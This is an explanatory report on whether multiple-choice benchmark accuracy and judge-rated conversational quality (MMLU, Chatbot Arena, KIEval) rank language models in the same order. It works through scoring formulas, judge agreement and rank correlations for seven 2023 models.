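# Do multiple-choice accuracy and conversational quality rank language models in the same order?

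## The two measures and what it means for them to disagree

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It writes by picking one continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT work this way. Many companies and research groups now offer language models, and most rankings of them are based on one of two kinds of measurement.

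The first measure comes from a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a tester gives to every model in the same form. If the questions come with answer options, the result is multiple-choice accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the correct option. The second measure is a conversational quality score. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads the model's replies in a dialogue and rates them on one or more aspects, such as logic or relevance.

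The two measures can rank models differently, even though a model needs knowledge to do well on both. A single fact from school physics is enough to show how.

### From a question to an accuracy

The best-known static benchmark with answer options is MMLU, for which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, had students collect 15,908 questions from practice exams and other free sources. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. An invented item of the same kind:

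> A rigid, sealed tank of air cools from 40 °C to 10 °C. What happens to the pressure inside?
> (A) It rises. (B) It falls. (C) It stays the same. (D) It drops to zero.

A model gets one point for picking the correct option and none for any other, and its accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of questions. Blind guessing among four options yields about 25%. When a test covers several subjects, the score also depends on whether it is averaged over questions or over subjects. Suppose a model gets 90% on a subject with 100 questions and 60% on a subject with 900. Its accuracy over all questions is 63%, while the average of the two subjects is 75%. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that the official MMLU script averages over questions.

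Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions, which can be marked by checking a letter against a key, because written answers are hard to mark and have no standard metric. Biderman and colleagues explain that the difficulty arises because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the language models being tested.

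A model that has only learned to continue text may follow a bare question with another question instead of an answer. Testers therefore often use few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question. A prompt without examples is called zero-shot. An MMLU prompt opens with a line that names the subject, continues with up to five questions and their answers, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". Hendrycks and colleagues fixed five examples for each subject so that every model could get the same ones.

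The tester now has to turn the model's output into one of four letters. The original MMLU method compares the probabilities that the next token (a word or fragment of a word) is "A", "B", "C" or "D". Suppose the model gives 30% to "B", 12% to "A", 8% to "C", 5% to "D" and 35% to "The". The method picks B and the model gets the point, although if it had written freely it would most likely have started a sentence. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, the company that ran that public ranking, describes a case where the most probable next token was "Zygote". Including solved examples in the prompt makes the model less likely to favor a token other than the four letters.

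Other testers use the probability of the option's text. The model assigns a probability to each token of "It falls.", given the prompt and the tokens before it. The tester adds up the logarithms:

log P(option | prompt) = Σ log p(token i | prompt, earlier tokens of the option)

The option with the highest sum of token log-probabilities counts as the model's pick. Each additional token lowers the sum, so short options have an advantage. For example, an option of two tokens at 50% each has a sum of −1.39, and one of six tokens at 70% each has a sum of −2.14, so the short option wins. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −0.36, and the long option wins. Another correction subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, so that common phrases don't have an advantage. The experiments in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) still use this method,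 collecting log-probabilities with and without the question for every option.

Evaluators can also let the model write and then look for a letter in its text. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, switched to this method for a public leaderboard because many companies' interfaces do not reveal token probabilities. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) add in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* that letter probabilities are of no use when the model reasons in writing before it answers.

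Finding the letter in a model's response can take some work. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a set-up for a harder successor of MMLU in which the model is prompted to think step by step and finish with a set phrase. A program then tries a list of patterns in order, from a letter at the beginning of one of the last five lines to any letter followed by a delimiter. Some testers instead use a second language model trained to extract the intended answer. If the search finds nothing, the model gets no point, even if its intended answer was correct.

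Testers choose a method partly based on the model's stage of training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), probabilities are more common for models that have only been through pretraining, the first phase of training on raw text, while generated answers are standard for models that have gone through the later phases. People call the result of either method "MMLU accuracy".

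### The same fact in a conversation

Suppose two invented models, Alder and Cedar, both pick B on the tank question. A user then asks each model whether an empty plastic bottle is leaking. The user had capped the bottle in a hot car, and it caved in after an hour in the fridge.

Alder replies: "No, a leak would have let air in. The air inside cooled, so its pressure dropped below the pressure outside, and the outside air pushed the soft walls in." Cedar replies: "Air pressure falls when air cools. Pressure is force per unit of area, and its unit is the pascal. Plastic is a light material, so the sides caved in. Remember that air pressure falls when air cools!"

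The user asks whether a glass jar would do the same. Alder answers that the pressure would drop in the jar too, but glass is stiff enough to keep its shape, and the lid may be harder to open. Cedar answers that glass jars are good for storing food and asks what the user would like to keep in one.

Cedar gets the physics right but states it twice, which makes the reply less concise. The reply also has a fault of logic, because the lightness of plastic does not explain why the sides caved in. It is weak on relevance because it doesn't answer the question about the leak, and mentioning the pascal doesn't help someone worried about one. The reply about jars ignores the bottle, which breaks the coherence of the dialogue. The tank question could not reveal any of these faults, because each model answered it with a single letter.

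Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, built a test of this sort from a real MMLU question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds. They followed it with a request for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*, have a judge rate such dialogues from 1 to 4 on accuracy and on the four aspects where Cedar did badly, using a procedure described in the next section. Accuracy here means how factually correct the judge considers a written reply. This report calls it "judged accuracy" to distinguish it from multiple-choice accuracy.

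### From a judge's verdicts to a ranking

A judge can rate each reply by itself. For example, when the language model GPT-4 grades MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks by Zheng and colleagues, it gives each reply a mark out of 10, and a model's score is the average of its 160 marks.

The alternative is to show the judge two replies and ask which is better. Chatbot Arena, a public website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), collects such choices from its visitors. A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because it is difficult to hold a large crowd to one marking scheme. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives a psychological argument for comparisons, taken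 from older work on judgement. Marking a single reply means comparing it with a standard held in mind, which can drift, while choosing between two replies requires no such standard.

Votes concern pairs, and a ranking needs one number for each model. The usual way to get it is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives every language model a strength, and sets the probability that a model of strength a beats a model of strength b at

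1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and these are the models' preference ratings. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the probabilities. Two models that were never compared directly can still get comparable ratings through the opponents they share. A preference rating doesn't separate the reasons for the votes. A vote for Alder over Cedar affects the ratings in the same way whether the voter preferred Alder's logic, brevity or tone.

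Human judging is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead, a practice that Zheng and colleagues call "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge model can score single replies or choose the better of two, and giving it a reference solution helps when it grades mathematics. Comparing every pair of models soon takes many runs, because ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring single replies takes far fewer runs, but the scores may miss small differences, and they are likely to change more than pairwise choices do when a different model is the judge.

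### Rank inversion

Now let Alder and Cedar go through a full static benchmark and a full set of rated dialogues, with these invented results:

| | Multiple-choice accuracy | Conversational quality score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 71% | 3.4 |
| Cedar | 78% | 2.9 |

Cedar scores higher than Alder on accuracy but lower on conversation. A pair of models that the two measures rank in opposite orders is called a rank inversion. The definition uses only the order because a percentage and a mark out of 4 have no common unit, so a lead of seven points cannot be compared with a lead of half a mark. In a longer list of models, the measures will rank some pairs in the same order and others in opposite orders, and a rank correlation summarizes the overall agreement as a number between −1 and 1.

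A company choosing an assistant for its customers would buy Cedar if it went by multiple-choice accuracy and Alder if it went by conversational quality. If Cedar were Alder's successor, its developer could announce a seven-point gain while users complained that the product had got worse, and both would have evidence. Both situations are plausible. Buyers do choose models from public leaderboards built on human votes, as Chen and colleagues note. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, complain that a better MMLU score regularly sets off hype about a new model, although nobody knows whether the score reflects the model's use in practice.

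### Form, setting and criterion

An inversion does not by itself show that either measure is faulty. Three things changed between the tank question and the bottle conversation, and any of them could have reversed the order.

A conversation requires the model to write an answer instead of choosing one. When a model is given options, it can rule out the bad ones or guess. The user with the bottle supplied no options, so the model had to produce its own explanation. Lyu and colleagues add that a model writing freely might give an answer that is not among the options. Letting the model reason in writing before it names a letter changes the form only partly, because it still chooses from the options.

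The setting changed from one isolated question to several turns. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static from interactive dialogue tests. In a static test, the later questions are the same whatever the model replies. MT-Bench is static, even though it includes second turns. In an interactive test, the next question depends on the last reply. KIEval is interactive because a language model called the interactor writes each follow-up for the candidate, the model under evaluation. The form and content of the prompts tend to change along with the number of turns. Users do not open with five solved examples, and they ask for holiday plans and stories, which cannot have an answer key.

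The criterion changes from whether an answer is correct to whether it is well argued, brief or simply preferred. It can change independently of the other differences, since a judge could read Alder's written replies and check only their facts. Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks similarly, by whether the questions are fixed or fresh and whether responses are judged against a known answer or by human preference. MT-Bench combines fixed questions with preference, while a weekly programming contest has fresh questions and answers that a computer can check.

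Studies usually vary only one or two of these. In their main comparison, Lyu and colleagues keep the questions, options and answer key the same and change only how the model gives its answer. A comparison of MMLU with Chatbot Arena changes both form and criterion, but it changes the setting only slightly, because the conversations that Chiang and colleagues collected averaged 1.3 turns. Correlations from these two designs therefore measure different things. If one study removes the answer options and finds close agreement, and another introduces human preference and finds little, both can be right, but the average of their correlations would not correspond to either comparison.

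## How a conversation is scored on accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness

KIEval changes the form, setting and criterion of a static benchmark but keeps its subject matter. Every dialogue starts from a benchmark question, so a model can get a multiple-choice accuracy and a conversational quality score on the same topics.

### From a test question to a dialogue

Yu and colleagues used the same late-2023 version of GPT-4 as both the interactor, which questioned the candidate, and the judge, which scored the candidate's replies. Each role had separate instructions. The questions came from five static benchmarks: MMLU, two sets of science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), a test of common sense about everyday scenes (HellaSwag) and a set of Chinese exam questions (C-Eval).

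Before any dialogue begins, GPT-4 answers the benchmark questions, and only those it gets right are kept, because a model that gets a question wrong is a poor judge of a conversation about it. Yu and colleagues used 200 of the remaining questions from each benchmark.

Suppose the candidate is given the tank question from the previous section and picks B. The interactor receives the question, the correct answer and the candidate's pick, and writes an opening question. It might ask whether the pressure would also fall if one wall of the tank were a piston that slides freely. (It would not, because the outside air would push the piston in until the two pressures matched again.) A candidate that has only learned the phrase "cooling lowers pressure" would pick B but get the piston question wrong. The judge marks the candidate's reply, and the interactor writes its next question based on the conversation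 so far, for up to five rounds. The judge marks only the replies to the interactor, not the original choice of B.

After each reply, the judge fills in a fixed form, writing a short comment and then a mark for each aspect, followed by an overall comment and mark. It can also end the conversation early for any of five reasons listed on the form: the candidate has left the topic, sent an empty reply, broken a rule, repeated itself or dropped the role of assistant. Yu and colleagues list invented content as a further reason in the body of their paper, but the form omits it, so a candidate whose replies are false but relevant can probably stay in for all five rounds. Dialogues averaged from 3.5 to almost 5 rounds, depending on the candidate and the benchmark.

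### The five aspects

The table gives shortened definitions. The replies on the right are invented answers to the piston question, each with a fault in the aspect it illustrates.

| Aspect | What the judge rates | A reply that would lose marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the reply is factually correct | "Yes, it would fall just as far as in the rigid tank." |
| Logic | Whether the reasoning is sound and supports the conclusion | "No, because pistons are made of metal." |
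| Relevance | Whether the reply stays on the topic and within the role of an assistant | "Car engines have pistons too. Which car do you drive?" |
| Coherence | Whether the reply fits the conversation and agrees with the candidate's earlier statements | "No, as I said," from a candidate that said yes a round earlier |
| Conciseness | Whether the reply is brief and clear, without padding or repetition | "No, it would not fall. It would stay the same, which means that it would not fall." |

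The marks are 1 (poor), 2 (below average), 3 (above average) and 4 (strong). There is no middle mark, so the judge has to choose between above and below average. Yu and colleagues also instruct it to mark each aspect independently, so that a low mark for one doesn't lower another. Accuracy and logic scores are nevertheless very close. Across seven candidates and five benchmarks, a candidate's averages for the two never differ by more than 3.3 points out of 100. Perhaps models that get the facts wrong also reason badly about them, or perhaps the judge doesn't really distinguish between the two. In either case, the logic score adds little to a ranking that already includes judged accuracy.

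The judge gives the overall score as a sixth judgement, based on the whole conversation, rather than averaging the other five. On the Chinese questions, MPT-7B, a small open model, averaged 53.6 across the five aspects but scored 44.9 overall. That is much closer to its scores for accuracy and logic (about 40 each) than to its 72.7 for relevance.

### From marks to a score

A dialogue of five rounds yields five marks for each aspect and five overall marks. Yu and colleagues combine each set into one number with a weighted average:

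score = Σ sᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−i/n)

Here sᵢ is the mark for round i, converted to a scale with a maximum of 1, and n is the number of rounds. For five rounds the weights are 0.819, 0.670, 0.549, 0.449 and 0.368, so the first reply accounts for 29% of the score and the last for 13%.

A candidate that starts well and gets worse might have converted marks of 1, 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Its weighted marks add up to 2.277 and the weights to 2.855, so its score is about 0.80. A candidate with the same marks in reverse order gets about 0.67. A plain mean would give both 0.73.

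The example assumes that a mark of 1 becomes 0 and a mark of 4 becomes 1, with even steps between them. Neither the paper nor the instructions that Yu and colleagues published with their code give the conversion. Dividing the marks by 4 would also make a perfect conversation worth 1, but the two candidates would then get 0.85 and 0.75. Both conversions are linear, so they rank models in the same order as long as every model's score covers the same number of rounds. However, a published score of 50 out of 100 could stand for an average mark of 2.5 under the first conversion or 2 under the second.

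Conversations that end early are a bigger problem, because the paper also gives no rule for scoring the rounds that never took place. Suppose a candidate gets a 4 in the first round and a 1 in the second, and the judge then stops the conversation. The score is 0.62 if n is the number of rounds played, but 0.29 if n stays at five and the missing rounds count as zero. This choice can change the order of models, since weaker candidates miss more rounds. Anyone who reimplements KIEval should first check the code to see which method it uses.

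### Agreement with human raters

To test the judge, Yu and colleagues sampled 100 conversations from all five benchmarks and all seven candidates. They cut each one to a single round to suit the older metrics in the comparison. Three annotators marked the candidate's replies from 1 to 4, and the average mark was the human score.

The annotators were all authors of the paper, although they had not seen the candidates' outputs before. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

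κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three pairs of annotators had chance-corrected agreement scores of 0.650, 0.642 and 0.580, with a mean of 0.624. If two people would agree on a quarter of the replies by chance, this mean corresponds to agreement on about 72% of them.

The next table uses the Pearson correlation to show how closely several automatic scores followed the human score. The correlation is 1 if two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

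| Automatic score | Pearson correlation with the human score |
|---|---|
| KIEval, overall | 0.814 |
| KIEval, logic | 0.768 |
| KIEval, accuracy | 0.761 |
| KIEval, coherence | 0.750 |
| KIEval, relevance | 0.633 |
| KIEval, conciseness | 0.611 |
| MT-Bench's grading method | 0.520 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs with a reference answer) | 0.280 |

Each annotator gave a reply a single overall mark, so nobody compared the judge's conciseness marks with human marks for conciseness. The correlation of 0.611 therefore doesn't mean that the judge is bad at rating conciseness. It may only mean that people care less about brevity than about facts when they form a general opinion of a reply. For the same reason, the 0.750 for coherence doesn't check the judge's coherence marks directly. The annotators also saw only one round, so they could see little of the earlier conversation that a coherent reply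 has to fit.

*LLM-EVAL* (Lin and Chen, 2023) compared a judge's marks with human ratings separately for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance. The judge, an early version of the language model Claude, marked all four in a single pass. In one set of dialogues, where the speakers had assigned personalities, the rank correlation between judge and humans ranged from 0.35 for grammar to 0.52 for relevance. In another, about set topics, it ranged from 0.21 for content to 0.43 for relevance. These figures don't carry over to KIEval, which used a different judge and different dialogues, but they suggest that a judge can be much better at marking one aspect than another. Detecting such a difference requires a human rating for each aspect, rather than a single one per reply.

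Some of KIEval's lead over MT-Bench (0.814 against 0.520) may be because the human annotators used the same scoring guide as the KIEval judge. The MT-Bench method has its own instructions and a ten-point scale. Both methods did use the same version of GPT-4 to mark the same replies, which makes the comparison fairer.

Yu and colleagues then ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to see what each contributed. The full procedure had a Pearson correlation of 0.768 with human scores. The correlation fell to 0.730 with equal weights for all rounds, to 0.737 without early stopping and to 0.691 with both changes. Kendall's tau, which compares only rankings, fell from 0.625 to 0.588 with equal weights but barely changed without early stopping (0.623).

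These differences are small for 100 conversations, and the paper reports no test of whether they exceed chance. It describes only single-round human scores and doesn't specify which round the annotators saw. If they usually saw the opening round, a formula that favors opening rounds would agree with their scores better for that reason alone, so the ablation is weak evidence that early replies deserve more weight. A user with a long problem to solve might reasonably prefer the candidate that recovers to the one that gets worse.

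### What a run costs

With GPT-4 as both interactor and judge, Yu and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one model on one benchmark at about $27, for 200 questions with five rounds each. The judge accounts for most of this cost and about three quarters of the GPT-4 tokens, because it processes the conversation again at every round and writes comments as well as scores. The interactor's questions are roughly 28 tokens each.

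KIEval scores each model separately, so ten models cost $279 and a hundred cost $2,796. Yu and colleagues estimate that comparing one pair of models directly costs $16, so comparing all pairs would cost $720 for ten models and $79,200 for a hundred. By these figures, pairwise comparison is cheaper only for four models or fewer. These costs exclude the computing time of the models being tested, which ranges from about 45 minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters to more than nine hours for one with 70 billion.

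### Design choices that shape the score

Judged accuracy is hard to compare with multiple-choice accuracy because the two are measured on different questions. Yu and colleagues calculate multiple-choice accuracy on a benchmark's whole test set (about 14,000 questions for MMLU), but the dialogues start only from questions that GPT-4 answered correctly. Suppose GPT-4 gets 80% of a benchmark right. One candidate answers 70% of those questions correctly and 30% of the rest, and another answers 65% and 50%. Both have a multiple-choice accuracy of 62%, but on the filtered questions the first scores 70% and the second 65%, because the filter removes the questions on which the second does better. The two measures could therefore differ even if the conversation added nothing. Recomputing multiple-choice accuracy on the 200 filtered questions would remove this difference and would take little work.

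The filter also protects less than it seems to, because it only shows that the judge can answer the original question. The judge marks replies to the interactor's questions, which have no answer key. It may know that the pressure in a rigid tank falls and still be wrong about the piston. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not be enough as the only judge for mathematics, programming and fact-checking.

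The conciseness score partly measures how well a model follows instructions, because the candidate's instructions ask for fewer than 200 words and for concise, accurate replies. A model that tends to ramble can still get a high mark if it follows instructions well, while one that ignores the limit gets a low mark. The score is therefore a poor guide to how long a model's replies will be when users don't mention length.

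The interactor's instructions matter even more because they determine what kind of conversation takes place. Yu and colleagues cast it as an expert interviewer and tell it that the candidate's answer is probably wrong. They instruct it to challenge the candidate's assumptions, avoid confirming errors, stay neutral and not teach. A candidate that correctly picked B may therefore face several rounds of doubt from a questioner that sounds like an expert. If it changes its answer, it loses marks for accuracy and may also lose marks for coherence because it contradicts itself. Steadiness under pressure is useful, but a user who just wants to know about a bottle doesn't test for it. Yu and colleagues did not run a version with a neutral interactor, so the size of this effect is unknown.

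Candidates also get different questions after the original one, and a confused reply may lead to an easier or a harder follow-up than a good one. Yu and colleagues switch off random sampling and fix the seed so that a repeated run gives the same dialogue and score, but two candidates' scores still come from different conversations.

### Other meanings of coherence

Scores with the same name can be defined quite differently. In KIEval, coherence is about how a reply fits into the conversation. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, use the word mainly for how well-formed a reply is. They steered models toward human values such as security or self-direction, partly by altering the models' internal activations, and wanted to know whether this damaged the writing. Their judge gives 0 to 100 points for grammar, fluency, internal consistency and the connection between sentences.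 They instruct it to judge only form and not to deduct points for replies that are wrong, unhelpful or dismissive. A single well-made sentence can get 85 points or more.

Under that rubric, "Yes, the jar would cave in too" could get a top score as an answer to the question about the glass jar, although it is false. The score still depends partly on relevance, because the judge may use earlier turns to assess continuity, and completely off-topic replies belong in the lowest band. In their main text, Liscio and colleagues describe it as a score for fluency and relevance.

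As intended, the rubric picked up the damage from strong steering, which pushed some models' scores below 15 points and largely broke down their text. Without steering, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both scored about 93. The rubric may therefore hardly distinguish between models that write normally, in which case a ranking based on it would consist mostly of near-ties.

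Some toolmakers define coherence more broadly than KIEval does. The metric in *Conversation LLM Judges*, Comet's documentation for a chatbot evaluation package, covers relevance, consistency, logical flow, keeping track of context across turns, and whether the conversation felt natural and helpful. Cedar's reply about storing food in jars would score badly on both this metric and KIEval's coherence. But a low score on Comet's metric would not show whether the reply was off topic, illogical or inconsistent with an earlier one, and KIEval scores these three faults separately. Liscio and colleagues treat grammar as central, and Lin and Chen score it separately, but none of KIEval's five definitions mentions it.

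## Comparing the two rankings, worked through on seven models

Yu and colleagues published both measures for seven models from 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced these seven, but the same calculations work for any set of models.

GPT-3.5 is the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Llama 2 is a family of Meta models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Mistral 7B, Yi-6B and MPT-7B are small open models from Mistral AI, 01.AI and MosaicML. The table gives each model's average over the five benchmarks. Every multiple-choice prompt contained five solved examples. The KIEval score is the judge's overall score.

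| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Rank | KIEval score | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 75.4 | 1 | 74.3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.1 | 2 | 92.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70.2 | 3 | 81.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 4 | 73.0 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 5 | 77.0 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4 | 6 | 72.4 | 6 | 0 |
| MPT-7B | 36.8 | 7 | 62.2 | 7 | 0 |

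### From ranks to correlations

Seven models form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. The table lists the models by accuracy, so a pair is inverted when the model listed higher has the worse KIEval rank. Yi-6B ranks above GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Llama 2 13B in accuracy but below all three in conversation. Mistral 7B ranks above Llama 2 13B in accuracy but below it in conversation. That makes 4 inverted pairs out of 21, or 19%.

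Kendall's tau turns this count into a correlation. With C pairs in the same order and D inverted pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

which here is (17 − 4) / 21 = 0.62. Tau is 1 if no pair is inverted, 0 if half of them are and −1 if all are. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, prefer tau to other rank correlations because it converts directly back into the share of inverted pairs, which is (1 − τ) / 2 when there are no ties.

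Spearman's rho uses the distance between a model's two ranks, d, and the number of models, n:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences in the table add up to 16, so rho is 1 − 96/336 = 0.71. Squaring gives large moves extra weight, so Yi-6B's fall of three places accounts for 9 of the 16.

Pearson's r works on the scores instead of the ranks. If x is a model's accuracy, y its KIEval score, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all models, then

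r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)² )

For the seven models r is 0.77. Spearman's rho is the same formula applied to ranks.

Whether 0.71 counts as high agreement depends on the threshold, and Remeli and Hardt found that some researchers use 0.7 and others 0.8. The share of inverted pairs is easier to use. Someone who picks two of these seven models at random and chooses the one with the higher accuracy has about a one in five chance of choosing the one that is worse at conversation, as measured by KIEval.

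### How much of the disagreement comes from Yi-6B

Three of the four inversions involve Yi-6B. Without it, rho rises to 0.94, tau to 0.87 and r to 0.92. The only inversion among the remaining 15 pairs is between Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, whose accuracies differ by 0.1 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that Yi-6B had seen test questions in training, which would be a reason to leave it out, but its effect on the correlation alone does not justify doing so.

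Leaving out C-Eval, the set of Chinese exam questions, also removes most of the disagreement, and it keeps all seven models. Yi-6B scores 71.5% on C-Eval, while the next best model, GPT-3.5, scores 50.8%. On the four English benchmarks alone, Yi-6B averages 76.3%, behind GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Rho over those four benchmarks is 0.93, with two inversions, one of which is between models whose KIEval averages differ by less than 0.1 points. Yi-6B's first place in the table therefore depends on one Chinese benchmark, and a buyer who needs an assistant for English would have little reason to worry about it.

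C-Eval also shows how differently the correlations can react to one model:

| Benchmark | Pearson's r | Pearson's r without Yi-6B | Spearman's rho | Inverted pairs (of 21) | Inverted pairs with Yi-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 3 | 2 |
| MMLU | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 5 | 3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| C-Eval | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 3 | 2 |

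Yu and colleagues calculated the Pearson figures, and the other columns are derived from their scores. On C-Eval, Pearson's r is 0.427 with Yi-6B and 0.924 without it, although rho is 0.86 with all seven models. Yi-6B ranks first in accuracy and third in conversation, a difference of only two places. But its scores are far from the line through the other six models, which lowers Pearson's r.

Yu and colleagues also pool all benchmarks, which gives 35 points instead of seven. The pooled r is 0.664, or 0.765 without Yi-6B. The second figure is lower than the r for any single benchmark without Yi-6B, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. GPT-3.5, for example, has lower accuracy on MMLU than on HellaSwag (58.2% against 76.6%) but a higher KIEval score (96.2 against 88.2). Pooling benchmarks with such differences obscures the relationship between accuracy and KIEval score across models.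 It also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the reported p-value, about 0.00001 for all 35 points, treats them as independent when they are five measurements from each of seven models.

Averages can also hide inversions. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B are in the same order on both averages, but on HellaSwag, Mistral 7B leads by 14.6 points in accuracy and trails by 6.1 points in conversation. Neither gap is small, and neither model is under suspicion. Across the five benchmarks, 17 of the 105 pairs are inverted, and 6 of those 17 do not involve Yi-6B.

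### Checking a suspicious score

GPT-3.5's MMLU score is worth checking before interpreting the inversions. Yu and colleagues report 58.2%, below Llama 2 70B (61.8%) and Yi-6B (61.9%). OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report lists 70.0%, also with five solved examples. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or different ways of extracting its answers.

With an MMLU score of 70.0%, GPT-3.5 would rank first on both measures. Its MMLU inversions with Llama 2 70B and Yi-6B would disappear, and rho on MMLU would rise from 0.65 to 0.79. Its inversion with Yi-6B in the five-benchmark average would remain, but GPT-3.5's average would rise to 74.5%, 0.9 points behind Yi-6B instead of 3.3. The overall rho would stay at 0.71 because no ranks in the average would change.

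This substitution only tests how sensitive the ranking is to the choice of published score. Properly correcting the scores would require running all seven models through the same procedure. Still, two published scores for nominally the same model differ by almost 12 points, which is more than many of the gaps that a ranking depends on.

### Aspect by aspect

The overall KIEval score can also hide differences between models. On ARC-Easy, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B are almost level in multiple-choice accuracy, at 92.7% and 92.3%. But Llama 2 70B is wordier in conversations that start from the same benchmark, scoring 79.6 for conciseness to GPT-3.5's 97.9, a gap of 18.3 points. The gap in judged accuracy is 6.8 points.

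The next table shows how well the ranking on each aspect agrees with the ranking by multiple-choice accuracy.

| Aspect | Spearman's rho, average of five benchmarks | Spearman's rho, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Judged accuracy | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Logic | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Coherence | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Relevance | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Conciseness | 0.04 | −0.18 |

Conciseness has almost no relation to multiple-choice accuracy, with a correlation of −0.18. MPT-7B ranks last in MMLU accuracy but second in conciseness, while Llama 2 70B ranks second in accuracy and sixth in conciseness. A weak model can plausibly give short answers as easily as a strong one. With only seven models, such a small negative correlation is not evidence that knowledge makes models long-winded.

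The low Spearman's rho for relevance is less informative than it looks, because five of the seven models score between 90.5 and 93.9 for relevance on MMLU and their order depends on differences of a point or two. Spearman's rho counts a swap between nearly equal models as much as any other swap. Pearson's r, which gives small differences little weight, is 0.69 for the same scores. On C-Eval, however, Pearson's r made the agreement look poor, so neither statistic is always the more cautious choice. It is easy to calculate both and look at the scores whenever they diverge.

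Judged accuracy may be the most useful row. Averaged over the benchmarks, it produces the same four inversions as the overall score. The most striking example is on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 7B trails Yi-6B by 33.9 points in multiple-choice accuracy (39.8% against 73.7%) but has an overall conversation score 7.7 points higher. Llama 2 7B leads on all five aspects, including judged accuracy, by 5.6 to 7.8 points. If Yi-6B's only faults were verbosity or a tendency to wander off topic, its judged accuracy would still be higher than Llama 2 7B's.

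For these models, the order already changes when the judge rates only facts, so added criteria such as brevity are not the main reason the rankings disagree. This suggests that the disagreement comes mainly from the other differences between the two measures. In the conversations, models write answers instead of choosing options, respond over several turns instead of one, and get follow-up questions that are not in the benchmark. This inference assumes that the judge really rated facts when it marked accuracy.

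### Whether the aspects are distinct

Averaged over the benchmarks, the five aspects give only three different rankings of the seven models. Judged accuracy, logic and coherence share one ranking, which is also the order of the overall score, while relevance and conciseness each give a different one. Logic and judged accuracy also agree on the order on four of the five individual benchmarks. On the fifth, ARC-Challenge, three models change places, but they are within half a point of each other on both aspects.

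Either the abilities themselves are correlated or the judge's marks show a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automatic essay marking, defines this effect as a correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what the true structure of ability explains. For example, a judge that finds a factual error might also mark down logic and coherence because of that error, despite the instruction to mark each aspect independently. KIEval's scores would look the same in either case.

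Judge models can keep criteria apart in other tasks. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two judge models with human experts and crowd workers, all of whom scored summaries on coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. For each source of scores, it computes Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, between every pair of criteria. A high alpha means the two scores rise and fall together. For the experts, alpha was 0.52 between coherence and relevance, 0.43 between consistency and fluency, and slightly negative for the other four pairs. The crowd workers' scores moved together for every pair, with alphas from 0.36 to 0.57. Both judge models separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did.

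The judges did not always group the criteria as the experts did, though. One judge, Google's Gemma 3, had its highest agreement between coherence and fluency (0.53), two criteria the experts kept apart. The paper also examines the judges' internal workings and finds that the scores are a poor guide to which criteria a judge separates internally. GPT-4 may therefore have distinguished accuracy from logic, even though a reader cannot tell them apart from KIEval's near-identical scores.

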